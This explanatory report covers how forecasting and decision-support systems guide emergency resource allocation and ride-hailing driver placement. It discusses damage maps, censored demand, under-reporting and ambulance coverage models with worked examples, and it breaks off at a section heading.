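# Decision-support AI for emergency resource allocation and ride-hailing driver deployment: reliability and accountability

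## What these systems do and who acts on them

Decision-support systems for emergency response and ride-hailing estimate where people will need help or a ride and recommend where to send vehicles, crews or supplies. Emergency managers use them after earthquakes and floods, and ambulance dispatchers use them every day. Drivers for ride-hailing companies such as Uber and DiDi use them to choose where to wait for the next fare.

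In August 2014 a magnitude 6.0 earthquake struck Napa, California. Within 11 minutes the state's transportation department, Caltrans, had a list of bridges to inspect. The list came from ShakeCast, a United States Geological Survey (USGS) program that uses a map of estimated shaking to compare the shaking at each bridge with thresholds set by the owner, then ranks the results. According to USGS's *Related Systems*, the map covered 2,720 state bridges and ShakeCast flagged 87 of them. Inspectors later confirmed minor damage at nine, all in the top 40% of the list, so an engineer working down from the top would have reached them all within about 35 stops. The ranking clearly saved work, but the account does not include a count of damage among the other 2,633 bridges, so it is unknown whether ShakeCast missed any damaged ones.

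Newer products are meant for the emergency manager of a whole city. One Concern, a Californian company, promised a damage map, coloured block by block, within 30 minutes of an earthquake. A company spokesman told Route Fifty (2019) that the map was a prediction and that the company aimed for 75% accuracy on building damage. After the Venezuelan earthquakes of June 2026, Catholic Relief Services and its partner Caritas Venezuela used damage maps from HASTE, a Microsoft tool, to identify the worst areas, according to Ya Libnan's *When disaster strikes, AI helps rescuers find where help is needed most* (2026), which draws on a Microsoft report. A HASTE operator labels some buildings in a satellite image and trains a model on those examples, and the model then labels buildings across the rest of the city.

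An Uber driver who has just dropped off a passenger in a quiet suburb sees a map in the app with some zones in grey. The darker the grey, the higher the forecast earnings for the next hour. Uber's *Earnings Heatmap* (2022) explains that the forecast combines the previous four weeks of earnings with current conditions, and is "not meant as a guarantee of earnings". The current version uses a neural network with more than 60 inputs to forecast the whole spread of hourly earnings in each small hexagon of the city. The map refreshes every ten minutes. *Enhancing Uber's Guidance Heatmap with Deep Probabilistic Models* (Yu, Ghulati and Eser, 2025) acknowledges that the map does not fully account for where the driver is or how long the trip to a zone would take, so the driver has to work that out before deciding whether to go.

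### From past records to action, and back

Both maps are part of the same process. Software estimates need from past records, then combines that estimate with an objective set by an organisation to produce a recommendation. A person acts on the recommendation or ignores it, and either choice creates new records that the software uses for its next estimate.

Earthquake systems use records of buildings, soils and earlier quakes. According to Jefferson Public Radio (2018), One Concern added live data such as magnitude and traffic, and checked its predictions against past earthquakes to revise the model. Uber's records are trip earnings from drivers who were online for at least 20 minutes. The problem with records is mostly that they omit people whose calls never got through or who found no car, which is called censored demand.

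The estimate is a probability or an expected quantity for a given place and time. Sparse data make it hard to produce. *Designing Decision Support Systems for Emergency Response* (Pettet, Baxter and colleagues, 2022) divided Tennessee's interstate highways into segments and the day into four-hour windows, and more than 99% of the resulting combinations of segment and window contained no crash. Estimates also go wrong when conditions stop resembling the training data (distribution shift). Uber's model, for example, got worse on holidays until engineers added holiday information.

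Estimates of building damage from the Venezuela earthquakes differed widely. Pulzo's *Gigante tecnológico usó inteligencia artificial para rescate de desaparecidos en Venezuela* (2026) reports that an early Microsoft analysis of the coastal town of Catia La Mar classed 9,134 of 29,027 buildings, or 31.5%, as damaged. A wider Microsoft analysis found damage in only 8,410 of 72,162 buildings, according to ENTER.CO's *Microsoft revela qué zonas sufrieron más daños tras los terremotos en Venezuela*, although Catia La Mar was again among the worst-hit places. The two counts are hard to reconcile unless the wider analysis used a stricter standard or left out part of the town. Using radar images, NASA and researchers in Oregon estimated that nearly 59,000 buildings were damaged or destroyed, according to tportal's *Analiza razmjera katastrofe*. Their estimate can't be used to check Microsoft's directly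 because the areas and methods differ. These differences in totals may not matter much to a manager choosing which district to search first, as long as the ranking of districts holds, but they matter a great deal to one deciding how many crews to request from abroad.

The objective is where somebody's priorities enter. Mukhopadhyay, Pettet and colleagues (2020), in *A Review of Incident Prediction, Resource Allocation, and Dispatch Models*, write the planning step as

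max over *y* of *G*(*y* | *f*)

where *y* is the set of vehicle positions, *f* is the model of where incidents happen, and *G* is a score that the decision-maker chooses. *G* might reward spreading ambulances across the city, or reaching callers quickly. In ride-hailing the candidates include drivers' idle time, riders' waiting time, unserved requests, drivers' income and the platform's gross sales, all of which appear in Wen, Li and Lau (2023), in *A Survey of Machine Learning-Based Ride-Hailing Planning*. An objective fails by leaving out something that people care about. Send every idle car to where requests are concentrated, Wen and colleagues point out, and other places may be left short. A damage map often has no stated objective at all. A manager who sends crews to the reddest blocks first is using broken buildings as a stand-in for people in need, and no overhead image can settle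 whether someone is alive under the rubble.

Areas that a system leaves blank mislead users most easily, because a hurried reader can take "unknown" for "nothing there". When T.J. McDonald of Seattle's emergency management office reviewed a simulated earthquake on One Concern's platform, he found a popular big-box store in grey, which meant that the software had not analysed it. Ohio State University's *This High-Tech Solution to Disaster Response May Be Too Good to Be True* reproduces the newspaper account. Cloud hid just over 3,000 buildings from Microsoft's wider survey of Venezuela. Uber leaves a zone unshaded when its forecast earnings are high but too variable.

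A person then acts, and can err by following bad advice or ignoring good advice. Drivers can also err together. Haferkamp, Ulmer and Ehmke (2022) warn in *Heatmap-based Decision Support for Repositioning in Ride-Sharing Systems* that a map all drivers see can send too many of them to one area, where each earns less while riders elsewhere cancel.

Finally, the actions people take on these predictions produce new data for the systems. One Concern said that it would use inspectors' reports to correct its predictions for every similar building, and this week's Uber trips become part of next week's forecast. This can create a feedback loop, because if nobody is sent to a district on the basis of a prediction, there will be little evidence from that district to show that the prediction was wrong.

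Improving one part of a system does not necessarily improve the result. Pettet and colleagues fed several crash forecasts into the same program for placing responders and simulated the response times. Forecasts with worse scores cut response times by more than those that scored best on standard measures such as the F1-score, which rewards catching crashes without raising false alarms.

### Decision support, allocation, dispatch and repositioning

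| Term | Meaning | Emergency example | Ride-hailing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Software gives a person a prediction or recommendation and leaves the final action to that person | Caltrans engineers get a ranked list and choose which bridges to visit | A driver reads the earnings map and chooses where to wait |
| Allocation | Deciding in advance how many vehicles, crews or supplies each area gets | A city stations three ambulances in its northern district overnight | A company that employs its drivers sets how many cars will wait near the station this evening |
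| Dispatch | Choosing which vehicle goes to a particular call or ride request | The nearest free ambulance goes to a crash | The platform matches a rider with a nearby car |
| Repositioning | Moving an idle vehicle towards an area where demand is expected | A free ambulance moves to a district whose own crews are all out | A driver without a passenger heads for a darker zone |

Decision support describes how software and a person divide the work, while the other three terms describe decisions, which can involve a person to varying degrees. A human dispatcher, guided by software, sends the ambulance, whereas a ride-hailing platform matches drivers to riders itself, and the driver can at most decline the match.

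Allocation decides where vehicles wait before anyone has called, and dispatch decides which vehicle to send after a call. In practice the two overlap. If the rule is always to send the nearest free vehicle, whoever decides where the ambulances wait has largely decided which one will go. Repositioning concerns one vehicle at a time, while allocation concerns the numbers in each area. This difference matters for platforms with self-employed drivers, which can calculate how many cars each district should have but cannot order anyone to go there. They have to achieve their allocation through thousands of separate repositioning choices.

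Call triage, deciding which callers get an ambulance, comes between allocation and dispatch. In the United States, a 911 call arrives with the caller's name and location attached automatically. A trained call-taker works out what kind of help the caller needs and may coach them through resuscitation. The call then passes to the ambulance or fire service, where a dispatcher picks a vehicle using a computer-aided dispatch system. If no vehicle is free, the incident joins a queue. A triage model therefore assesses one person's current need rather than an area's future need, as an allocation model does. Its advice matters most when calls outnumber ambulances. When a vehicle is free, American services must generally send one, and agencies told Pettet and colleagues that severity is too hard to judge from a call to justify sending any vehicle but the nearest.

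A damage map can be used to triage whole neighbourhoods. Time magazine described this as One Concern's appeal, since rescuers could go first to the areas most likely to be worst hit instead of answering 911 calls in the order they came in. Ride-hailing has no close counterpart because nobody ranks riders by need. Surge pricing, which raises fares when cars are scarce, sorts riders by what they are willing to pay.

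### How the two settings differ

An Uber forecast covers one hour, and the company can check it against earnings data when the hour ends. Ambulance services also learn a good deal from ordinary days, because crashes and medical emergencies are frequent and each one yields a response time. Systems for large disasters are harder to check, because a city may wait decades for the earthquake that would test them. *Should We Fear What Technology Can Deliver?* (Holdeman, 2019) was favourable to One Concern but still called its product basically "untested" in a large disaster.

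The time available to decide also varies, and it is shortest where a mistake can be deadliest. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues learned from American fire departments that choosing a responder typically takes a few seconds. An emergency manager has minutes or hours. The World Food Programme says that one of its tools cut the analysis of drone images after Hurricane Fiona in 2022 from as much as three weeks to hours, soon enough to use the assessment in directing aid. A ride-hailing driver can take as long as he likes, although the map will have changed in ten minutes, and no one's life depends on how quickly he decides.

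A dispatcher's error makes somebody wait minutes longer, which can be fatal in a cardiac arrest. An emergency manager's error can leave a crew searching lightly damaged streets while people are trapped elsewhere. For the driver, the loss is fuel and unpaid time. If he spends 15 minutes driving to a dark zone and finds it already full of other cars, he has earned nothing for a quarter of the forecast hour.

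A caller who waits too long for an ambulance never saw the recommendation, does not know that one existed, and cannot tell whether another vehicle could have come sooner. A ride-hailing driver who chose to follow the map can count his loss that evening and stop trusting it. This gives ride-hailing a crude form of correction that emergency callers lack. It is incomplete because riders in the districts that drivers have left also wait longer, and they did not see the map either.

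### Why advice can decide the outcome

The dispatcher, the emergency manager and the driver are all formally free to depart from what the software recommends, but how much that freedom matters depends on what other information they have. If the rule is to send the nearest free ambulance and the software computes which one is nearest, the only real decision left to a dispatcher with a few seconds is whether to distrust the software. The emergency manager has more time but may have no other overview of the city. One Concern's spokesman said that before such maps, officials pieced together a picture of a fire from callers reporting smoke or a red glow. Early in a disaster, the reports that would give a manager a reason to overrule the map may not have come in.

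The effect of a driver-deployment system depends on the combined choices of many drivers. A system failure at Uber once hid the surge map, which shows where fares are currently higher, from some drivers in ten large cities while others could still see it. *Surge Pricing Moves Uber's Driver-Partners* (Lu, Frazier and Kislev, 2018) compared how the two groups' behaviour changed and concluded that seeing the map explained between 10% and 60% of drivers' decisions about where to position themselves. The range is wide, and Uber published the study. Even at the low end, whoever designs the map moves a noticeable part of the fleet without giving orders. A forecast with no guarantee probably moves fewer drivers, because the surge map shows fares that are already higher.

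Haferkamp and colleagues cite research in which self-employed drivers resisted directions that seemed counterintuitive or came without a clear reason. In disaster work, practitioners seem to have been more accepting than expected. Manzini, a researcher who helped deploy models that assess damage from drone images, had worried about the harm the models' errors might do, but told Data-Smart City Solutions that practitioners "really tolerate errors well". That could mean that they check each prediction against reports from the ground, or that they act on the map and accept some wasted trips. The difference matters for accountability, the duty to explain and justify a decision to a body that can impose consequences, because only practitioners who check can give their own grounds for a decision.

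## Estimating where help or rides will be needed

Organisations base their estimates of need on what they can count. After an earthquake or a flood, responders mostly count buildings. Ambulance services count past calls, and ride-hailing companies count what riders and drivers did in the last hour or the last few weeks. These counts are proxies for the number of people who need help or a ride, and they tend to be least reliable where and when need is greatest.

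### Damage after an earthquake or flood

A damage forecast begins with conditions at each site: how hard the ground shook, or how deep the water stood. For earthquakes, the next step uses a fragility curve, which gives the probability that a building of a particular type suffers at least a particular grade of damage at each level of shaking. Engineers commonly write it as

P(damage ≥ *d* | *x*) = Φ( ln(*x* / θ) / β )

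Here *x* is the shaking at the site, θ is the level of shaking at which half of such buildings reach damage grade *d*, and β controls how gradually the curve rises. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. Engineers estimate θ and β by fitting the curve to surveys of past earthquakes or to simulations of how a structure fails, and use expert judgement where they have neither.

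In an invented example, a block has 40 brick buildings and 200 timber-framed houses. For severe damage, θ is 0.3 g for brick and 0.9 g for timber, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and β is 0.6 for both. If the block shakes at 0.45 g, each brick building has a 75% chance of severe damage and each timber house has about a 12% chance. Adding up the probabilities gives 30 brick buildings and 25 timber houses, or about 55 in all. Brick buildings are a sixth of the buildings on the block but account for more than half of the expected severe damage, so a city with poor records of its building types will get the total wrong even if its shaking data are perfect.

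The total is less certain than it looks because all 240 buildings share one estimate of the shaking. If the buildings' outcomes were independent, the true count would usually fall within about 11 of the forecast. But if the block actually shook at 0.3 g, the expected count would drop to about 27, and adding more buildings would not average out that error.

Flood models use water depth instead of shaking, and the curve often gives the share of a building's value lost at each depth rather than a probability. Adding up the losses across buildings gives a total in money. That suits insurers, but it is a poor guide for rescue crews because it ranks a street of expensive houses above a street of cheap ones under the same depth of water.

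A faster method estimates an earthquake's impact without considering buildings. The European-Mediterranean Seismological Centre (EMSC), which collects earthquake reports from the public, compares the expected shaking with the number of people living in the area and calibrates the result on past earthquakes. In November 2019, a magnitude 6.4 earthquake killed 51 people in Albania. *Rapid Public Information and Situational Awareness After the November 26, 2019, Albania* (Bossu, Fallou and colleagues, 2020) reports that the centre's software produced an estimate in 10 minutes and correctly predicted significant damage near the epicentre.

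Analysts can use satellite and drone images to look for damage that has already happened. Most tools for this, including HASTE, are trained on buildings that people have labelled. The software crops the image to each building, often compares it with an earlier image, and assigns a damage grade or a probability for each grade. Crews have to wait until a satellite passes over in clear weather or someone flies a drone. An intact roof can also hide a collapsed ground floor, and a model trained on one disaster may misgrade buildings in another.

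Even a fairly accurate classifier can get totals badly wrong. Suppose a classifier finds 80% of damaged buildings and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. In a district of 10,000 buildings, 500 of them damaged, it flags 400 damaged buildings and 475 sound ones, which overstates the damage by 75%. In a district of the same size with 5,000 damaged buildings, it flags 4,250, which understates the damage by 15%. The harder-hit district still has far more flagged buildings, so the ranking is correct even though both totals are wrong.

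### Emergency calls by area and hour

Ambulance calls are frequent enough for a service to forecast them from past calls. The usual method divides the city into areas and the week into hours, and gives each combination, or cell, an expected number of calls, λ. The Poisson distribution then gives the probability of *n* calls:

P(*N* = *n*) = e^(−λ) λ^*n* / *n*!

The formula suits events that have many chances to happen but are very unlikely each time, such as a crash among thousands of passing cars, provided that one event does not make another more likely.

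If a district had 52 calls between 6 and 7 p.m. over the last 104 Tuesdays, its average for that hour (λ) is 0.5 calls. Under a Poisson model, the chance of no call in that hour next Tuesday is 61%, of exactly one call 30%, and of two or more 9%. A district with a single ambulance would therefore get a second call within that Tuesday hour about once every 11 weeks.

A forecaster can also calculate λ by multiplying the number of calls expected across the whole city in a given hour by the share expected at each location, as *Predicting Ambulance Demand* (2015) does for Toronto. If the city expects 40 calls and the district accounts for 1.25% of them, λ is again 0.5. The split helps because the city total is estimated from far more calls than any one district receives. Before this paper, researchers had paid much less attention to predicting the shares than the total, although dispatchers need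 the shares to place vehicles. Forecasters commonly use Poisson regression to include rain or traffic, with each factor multiplying λ by a fixed amount. If rain multiplies it by 1.35, the district's rate on a wet Tuesday is about 0.68.

Estimates become unreliable when the cells are small, as in the Tennessee highway data, where nearly all of them were empty. Suppose that a road segment's true rate is 0.01 crashes per four-hour window, and a planner estimates it from one year of Tuesday evenings. About 59% of such segments will have no recorded crashes, so the planner will estimate their rate as zero. Those with a single crash will get an estimate of 0.019, nearly double the true rate. A planner who relies on these estimates will place ambulances according to where crashes happened to occur last year. Larger cells contain more crashes, but they also combine a dangerous junction with the quiet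 road beside it. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues therefore advise designers to test how much their results change with cell size.

Incidents also come in clusters. Ice raises the risk of a crash on every road at once, and one crash can cause another in the traffic behind it. Suppose the rate in the earlier district is 0.2 on nine evenings out of ten and 3.2 on the tenth, when the roads freeze. The average is still 0.5, but three or more calls now arrive on 6.3% of evenings, compared with 1.4% under the simple Poisson model. The model therefore underestimates by a factor of more than four how often the district is likely to run out of ambulances.

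In the simple model, the variance of the count equals its mean. In the icy example, the mean is 0.5 but the variance is 1.31. Crash data also typically have a variance greater than the mean, according to Mukhopadhyay and colleagues. A Poisson-gamma model, also known as a negative binomial, fits such data better because it lets the rate vary. But it performs poorly with small samples and low average counts, which small cells produce.

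Zero-inflated models account for the empty cells by assuming that some cells are in a separate state that produces only zeros. They fit crash data better, but the assumption is implausible for any road with traffic. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues agree with an earlier critique by Lord and colleagues, who showed that light traffic and very small cells can produce the extra zeros without such a state.

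Pettet and colleagues found that even zero-inflated models failed on the Tennessee data. They grouped road segments with similar crash patterns so that predictions for each segment could draw on records from the whole group. They then resampled the data until windows with and without a crash were equally common in the most crash-prone group, and kept the other groups in proportion. Resampling makes it easier for a model to tell risky segments from safe ones. It must also inflate the predicted probabilities unless someone corrects them afterwards, because crashes are far rarer on the road than in the resampled data. The output is therefore safer to read as a ranking, and first responders told the team that ranking segments by risk was useful for placing vehicles.

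### Rides in the next half hour

Ride demand can change within minutes, but a platform has plenty of fresh data. Demand in an area usually resembles demand there a few minutes ago and at the same hour last week, and it often moves with demand in neighbouring areas. A toy model might add half the current number of requests in the area, a fifth of the average in neighbouring areas, and three-tenths of the number in the area at this hour last week. If those numbers are 40, 60 and 30, the forecast is 20 + 12 + 9 = 41 requests. Neural networks learn weights like these from past data and can vary them with the situation, so that requests in a neighbouring area count for more when a crowd is leaving a stadium there than on an ordinary night.

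Uber's *Forecasting Models to Improve Driver Availability at Airports* describes a model that forecasts driver shortages at a single airport from recent data. Every five minutes, Uber's software summarises market conditions and passenger numbers on arriving and departing flights. A neural network uses the last hour of these summaries to forecast the shortage for each five-minute interval of the next half hour. Uber was still developing the feature that would use the forecast to summon nearby drivers.

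Uber's other airport forecasts go to drivers, who want to know how long they will wait at the airport before they drive there. Drivers at an airport join a queue and get requests roughly in order of arrival. Uber's original model estimated the number of drivers in the queue, forecast the number of requests per minute, and used a rule to turn the two into a waiting time. With 30 drivers ahead and three requests a minute, a new arrival should wait ten minutes. Errors in the two estimates can compound. If the model counts only 24 drivers and expects 3.6 requests a minute, each figure is off by a fifth, but the forecast wait is under seven minutes, which is a third too short.

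Airport queues are also less orderly than a simple rule implies. Some drivers at the front refuse cheap trips because they have waited so long, and others leave the queue. Drivers returning from a short trip often get priority, and a driver who has just dropped off a passenger may soon be matched with another. The old forecasts were particularly inaccurate for waits of under 15 minutes, perhaps because a few unexpected drivers make a large difference to a short queue. Uber's engineers also found it hard to monitor the accuracy of a system made of two models and a rule.

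Uber's engineers replaced their earlier method with a single model trained on how long drivers actually waited for a request. These times already reflect refusals and priority rules, so the engineers no longer need to work out each effect separately. They first had to clean the recorded times, which contained extreme values and were inconsistent in hours with many immediate re-matches. Precision for short waits, the share of predicted short waits that really were short, rose by 30 percentage points. Uber does not give the starting level, so a driver cannot tell how often a predicted short wait still turns into a long one.

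The new target has another weakness. A driver who gives up after 50 minutes never receives a request, so he has no actual waiting time for the model to learn from. Uber does not explain how it handles these drivers. If it leaves them out, long waits will be too rare in the training data and the forecasts will be too optimistic.

### Need, requests and served requests

The same gap affects riders on a larger scale. Suppose that 100 people in one area want rides and 60 cars are free. The trip record will show 60 rides, and a model trained on it will forecast about 60 for the same hour next week. If 60 cars turn up then, the new record will seem to confirm the forecast. The 40 rides missing from the record are the censored demand. Gammelli, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020) point out in *Estimating Latent Demand of Shared Mobility through Censored Gaussian Processes* that supply limits how much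 demand an operator can observe. A scheme with 100 bicycles may record 100 in use when more people wanted one.

Suppose 100 people need a ride, 80 request one and 60 get one. A company that trains its model on requests will estimate need more closely than one that trains on completed trips, because requests include the 20 people who asked for a car and didn't get one. But they still leave out the 20 who saw a high fare or a long wait and took the bus.

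| System | What it predicts | Who or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Fragility-curve forecast | Damaged buildings, as a stand-in for need | Whether anyone was inside |
| Image classification | Visible damage, as a stand-in for need | Hidden collapses, and people who need help in sound buildings |
| Poisson model of ambulance calls | Requests | Emergencies that nobody reported |
| Uber's airport waiting-time model | Time until a request reaches a driver | Travellers who never made a request |
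| Uber's earnings map | Earnings from served requests | Riders who found no car |
| Model of taxi or bicycle pickups | Served requests | People who gave up or found nothing available |

Damage forecasts are the only forecasts discussed here that don't depend on anyone asking for help. That is a big advantage in the first hours of a disaster, when people in the worst-hit area may be unable to call. Hurricane Melissa knocked out power and mobile service in many parts of Jamaica in October 2025 and left some residents with no way to call for help, according to Bloomberg's *It Will Take Days to Know the Impact From 2025’s Worst Hurricane* (2025). In the town of Black River, where every building was damaged, an official told Good Morning America (2025) that "we are unable to do any rescuing". A count of calls would have missed people who could not phone, and so few rescues were possible that counting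 them would have missed nearly everyone who needed help.

A lack of reports from an area can be a sign of damage if the expected number of reports is known. EMSC runs an app called LastQuake, which people open when they feel shaking, and knows roughly where it is installed. In the first eight minutes after the Albanian earthquake, fewer than 5% of users within 20 km of the epicentre opened the app, although more than 1,000 users lived in the area where the damage occurred. The rate was higher further away. Bossu and colleagues call this ring of activity around a quiet centre the "doughnut effect", and it was EMSC's first sign of probable damage. A local network failure produces the same pattern, so the effect doesn't prove that there is damage.

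Users within 13 km of the epicentre did send reports later. Half an hour after the earthquake, these reports suggested slight damage, but by the end of the hour they suggested heavy damage. An emergency manager who relied on the reports at 30 minutes would have underestimated the disaster. Albania was also close to a best case for this method, since about 25,000 people there had installed the app because of an earthquake two months earlier.

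### How unequal is reporting?

Even when their phones work, people differ in how readily they report problems. This difference is hard to measure because a district with few reports may simply have few problems. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, addressed this by using repeat reports about the same incident. Once somebody has reported a fallen tree, the tree is known to exist, so if nobody else reports it for the next week, the reason can only be that nobody else saw it or bothered to call.

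Their simplest estimate of the reporting rate *r* is

*r* = (total repeat reports) / (total time during which repeats could arrive)

The observation period for each incident starts at the first report and ends no later than when the city inspects it or begins work. If a district produces 12 repeat reports over a combined 60 days of observation, *r* is 0.2 reports a day, and the first report of an incident there takes an average of 1/*r*, or five days, to arrive.

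Liu and colleagues applied a fuller version to 223,416 requests about street trees in New York. For a hazardous tree in poor condition, the estimated average delay before the first report was 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. Reports came faster from areas with higher incomes, more graduates and a larger share of white residents, even after the researchers accounted for the type and severity of the problem. The city's response added further delay, and it resolved the most dangerous incidents within about two days of their occurrence in Manhattan and 14 days in Queens.

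The method works only if people report independently and at a steady rate, and the city logs duplicate reports. Liu and colleagues suggest it could work for 911 calls about incidents with several independent witnesses. A crash on a busy road would qualify, but a cardiac arrest at home would not, because there may be only one person who could call. An ambulance service therefore can't use the street-tree figures to estimate how many medical emergencies go unreported. Even crash records have gaps, because people often don't report crashes without serious injuries.

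### Correcting for the missing demand

Bicycle and ride-hailing operators often correct censored data by discarding the hours when vehicles ran out, or by replacing them with the average from comparable hours when vehicles were available. Both methods assume that the hours when vehicles ran out were otherwise like the rest, which is doubtful because vehicles run out when demand is unusually high.

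A censored model keeps the record and changes how it counts. When cars were available, a recorded 60 means that demand was 60. When they ran out, it means that demand was at least 60. If *f* is the model's estimate, σ the size of its random error and *y* the recorded number, Gammelli and colleagues score an ordinary hour by the normal probability density at *y*, and score a sold-out hour by

1 − Φ( (*y* − *f*) / σ )

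If σ is 20 and an hour sold out at 60, a demand estimate of 60 scores 0.5 and an estimate of 100 scores 0.98. An ordinary model, which ignores the sell-out, would favour 60 over 100 by a factor of about seven. But an estimate of 200 scores almost exactly 1, so the sold-out hour alone sets no upper limit. To limit the estimate, the model has to assume that demand varies smoothly or repeats itself, so that it can use evidence from hours that did not sell out. The operator must also know which hours sold out.

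Gammelli and colleagues tested the method on 379 days of bicycle rentals in Copenhagen. They treated the historical record as true demand, reduced it on days when a group of rental points had run out of bicycles, and checked how well each model recovered the original. All the models that used the full record did about equally well when the reduction was slight. As it grew, the ordinary model's estimates moved towards the reduced figures, while the censored model's stayed much closer to the original. Dropping the affected days gave acceptable but mostly worse results. The test is encouraging, but the original record was already missing customers who had found no bicycle, and nobody knows whether the model could recover that missing demand.

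Emergency managers usually have no equivalent of a sold-out sign. Nobody tells them which silent districts are silent because residents are fine. Agostini, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing*, used the neighbours to fill the gap. If everyone around a silent area reports flooding, the area has probably flooded too. For an area with no report, their model implies

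P(flooded | no report) = *p*(1 − *q*) / [ *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*) ]

where *p* is the probability of flooding judged from the neighbours and *q* is the probability that residents of a flooded area report it. Take *p* as 0.6. Where *q* is 0.9, silence is reassuring and the probability of flooding falls to 13%. Where *q* is 0.3, silence tells the city little and the probability is still 51%.

The researchers fitted the model to New York's flood reports from the first hours after Hurricane Ida in 2021, when only 177 of 2,221 census tracts had any reports. Combining data from three storms, they estimated that the reporting rate for white residents was on average 24% higher than for Black residents and 18% higher than for Hispanic residents. When they simulated sending inspectors to 100 tracts with no reports, the version of the model that accounted for these differences chose tracts whose residents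 better matched the population.

The researchers had no record of actual floods, so they could not check whether those tracts had flooded. They instead tested the model on later reports, which suffer from the same under-reporting. The model ranked a tract with a later report above one without 68% of the time, compared with 65% for a simple count of neighbouring tracts with reports. Allowing for demographic differences did not improve the 68% figure. In data simulated from the model's own assumptions, where the true floods were known, it ranked flooded tracts above dry ones 64% of the time. This accuracy is useful for choosing where to look first, but it is weak evidence that a district with no reports is safe. The method also assumes that there are no false reports and that floods spread across tract boundaries, though flooding from a single blocked drain may not.

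Other sources can fill some of the gaps. Pettet and colleagues combined reports from Waze, a navigation app, with traffic and weather data, and detected more than 40% of incidents in Nashville earlier than the usual channels did. This presumably helps least on roads with few Waze users. Liu and colleagues propose scheduled inspections in areas where reports come in slowly, and New York's parks department was considering them.

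Inspections are the most direct check on these corrections, and they are much easier for a ride-hailing company than for an emergency manager. The company can send 80 cars instead of 60 to the same area next week. If all 80 find passengers, the old record understated demand, and if only 62 do, it was nearly right. To check a district that has sent no calls, an emergency manager has to send a crew there while other people are calling for help.

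## Turning a forecast into a placement of vehicles

A planner who expects 10 calls in one district and 5 in another still has to decide where to put three ambulances. The best placement depends on how far an ambulance can drive in the time allowed and how often it will already be out on a call. It also depends on the planner's goal, because the placement that reaches the most callers can leave some places with no ambulance.

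### Reaching as many callers as possible

Planners usually start from a time limit. Dutch ambulances should arrive within 15 minutes of the call in 95% of cases, according to van den Berg, Kommer and Zuzáková (2015), in *Linear formulation for the Maximum Expected Coverage Location Model with fractional coverage*. An area counts as covered if an ambulance can reach it from its station within the limit. The maximal covering problem, which Church and ReVelle set out in 1974, is to choose sites for a fixed number of stations so that the covered areas contain as many expected calls as possible:

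max Σ *d*ᵢ*y*ᵢ, subject to *y*ᵢ ≤ Σ *x*ⱼ (over the sites *j* within reach of area *i*) and Σ *x*ⱼ = *p*

Here *d*ᵢ is the number of calls expected in area *i*, and *p* is the number of stations the service can afford. *x*ⱼ is 1 if site *j* gets a station and 0 if not. *y*ᵢ is 1 if area *i* counts as covered, which the first constraint allows only if at least one site within reach has a station.

Picking the best sites one at a time doesn't always give the best combination. Suppose the forecast for four areas along a road is 5, 6, 6 and 5 calls. A central site reaches the middle two areas (12 calls), a western site reaches the first two (11) and an eastern site reaches the last two (11). The planner should build in the centre if there is money for only one station, but in the west and east if there is money for two, because together they cover all 22 calls. Keeping the central station and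 adding either of the others covers only 17.

The weakness of this model is that it treats every ambulance as permanently free. Daskin (1983), in *A Maximum Expected Covering Location Model*, replaced yes-or-no coverage with expected coverage. If each ambulance is busy with probability *q*, and *k* ambulances can reach an area, the chance that all of them are busy is *q*^*k*. An area with demand *d* therefore has an expected coverage of

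*d*(1 − *q*^*k*)

In the two-district example from the start of this section, the expected number of calls is 10 in A and 5 in B. Each of the three ambulances can cover only one district, and *q* is 0.4.

| Ambulances in A | Ambulances in B | Calls covered in A | Calls covered in B | Total out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 9.36 | 0 | 9.36 (62%) |
| 2 | 1 | 8.4 | 3 | 11.4 (76%) |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 4.2 | 10.2 (68%) |
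| 0 | 3 | 0 | 4.68 | 4.68 (31%) |

The best placement is two ambulances in A and one in B. The older model rates this the same as one in A and two in B, because it counts all 15 calls as covered either way. Expected coverage distinguishes them because it counts a smaller gain for each extra ambulance in a district. The first ambulance in A adds 6 calls and the second 2.4, while the first in B adds 3 and the second 1.2. A fourth ambulance should go to B, because a third in A would add only 0.96.

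The refinement does not always change the plan. *Optimization-Augmented Machine Learning for Vehicle Operations in Emergency Medical Services* (2025) used the maximal covering model to assign ambulances to home stations, based on six months of calls, and reports that the expected-coverage model gave similar results. The refinement should matter most where ambulances are often busy. Van den Berg and colleagues observed that ambulances in the Amsterdam region were busy 42% of the time. At that level, an address with three ambulances within reach has a 92.6% chance that at least one is free, and an address with four has a 96.9% chance. An address would therefore need four to meet the 95% standard by itself, even if every free ambulance arrived on time.

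A free ambulance may not arrive in time because of traffic or weather. Van den Berg and colleagues therefore give each pair of station and area a probability of arriving in time. In one of their examples, three stations with one ambulance each have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 of reaching an area in time. If each ambulance has a 0.4 probability of being busy (*q* = 0.4), the expected coverage is about 76%. Rounding the three probabilities to 1, 1 and 0 raises this estimate to 84%.

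### When ambulances are busy together

The term *q*^*k* is correct only if ambulances are busy independently of one another. This is rarely true, because calls come in clusters, and when one ambulance is out, its neighbour takes the next call.

Suppose half of all shifts are quiet, with 6 calls in A and each ambulance busy 20% of the time, and the other half are hectic, with 14 calls and each ambulance busy 60% of the time. The averages are still 10 calls per shift and 40% of the time busy. But A's two ambulances cover only 7.4 calls on average instead of 8.4, because most calls come during the hectic shifts, when both ambulances are more likely to be out.

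Daskin's model also gives every ambulance the same busy probability. This is plausible with two ambulances in A and one in B, where each has five calls to answer, but not with one in A and two in B, where the ambulance in A has ten calls and those in B have two and a half each. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues point out that vehicles near places with many incidents are busy more of the time, so a shared *q* overstates coverage there.

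*Maximal expected covering location problem. Revisited* relaxed these assumptions with a hypercube queueing model, which calculates how often each combination of free and busy vehicles occurs. The model predicted different coverage from Daskin's. It also needs more computation, because the number of combinations doubles with each added vehicle, from eight for three ambulances to 262,144 for 18. A reasonable compromise is to use the simple formula to find a few good placements and then compare them in a detailed simulation.

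### Total coverage or a guarantee for everyone

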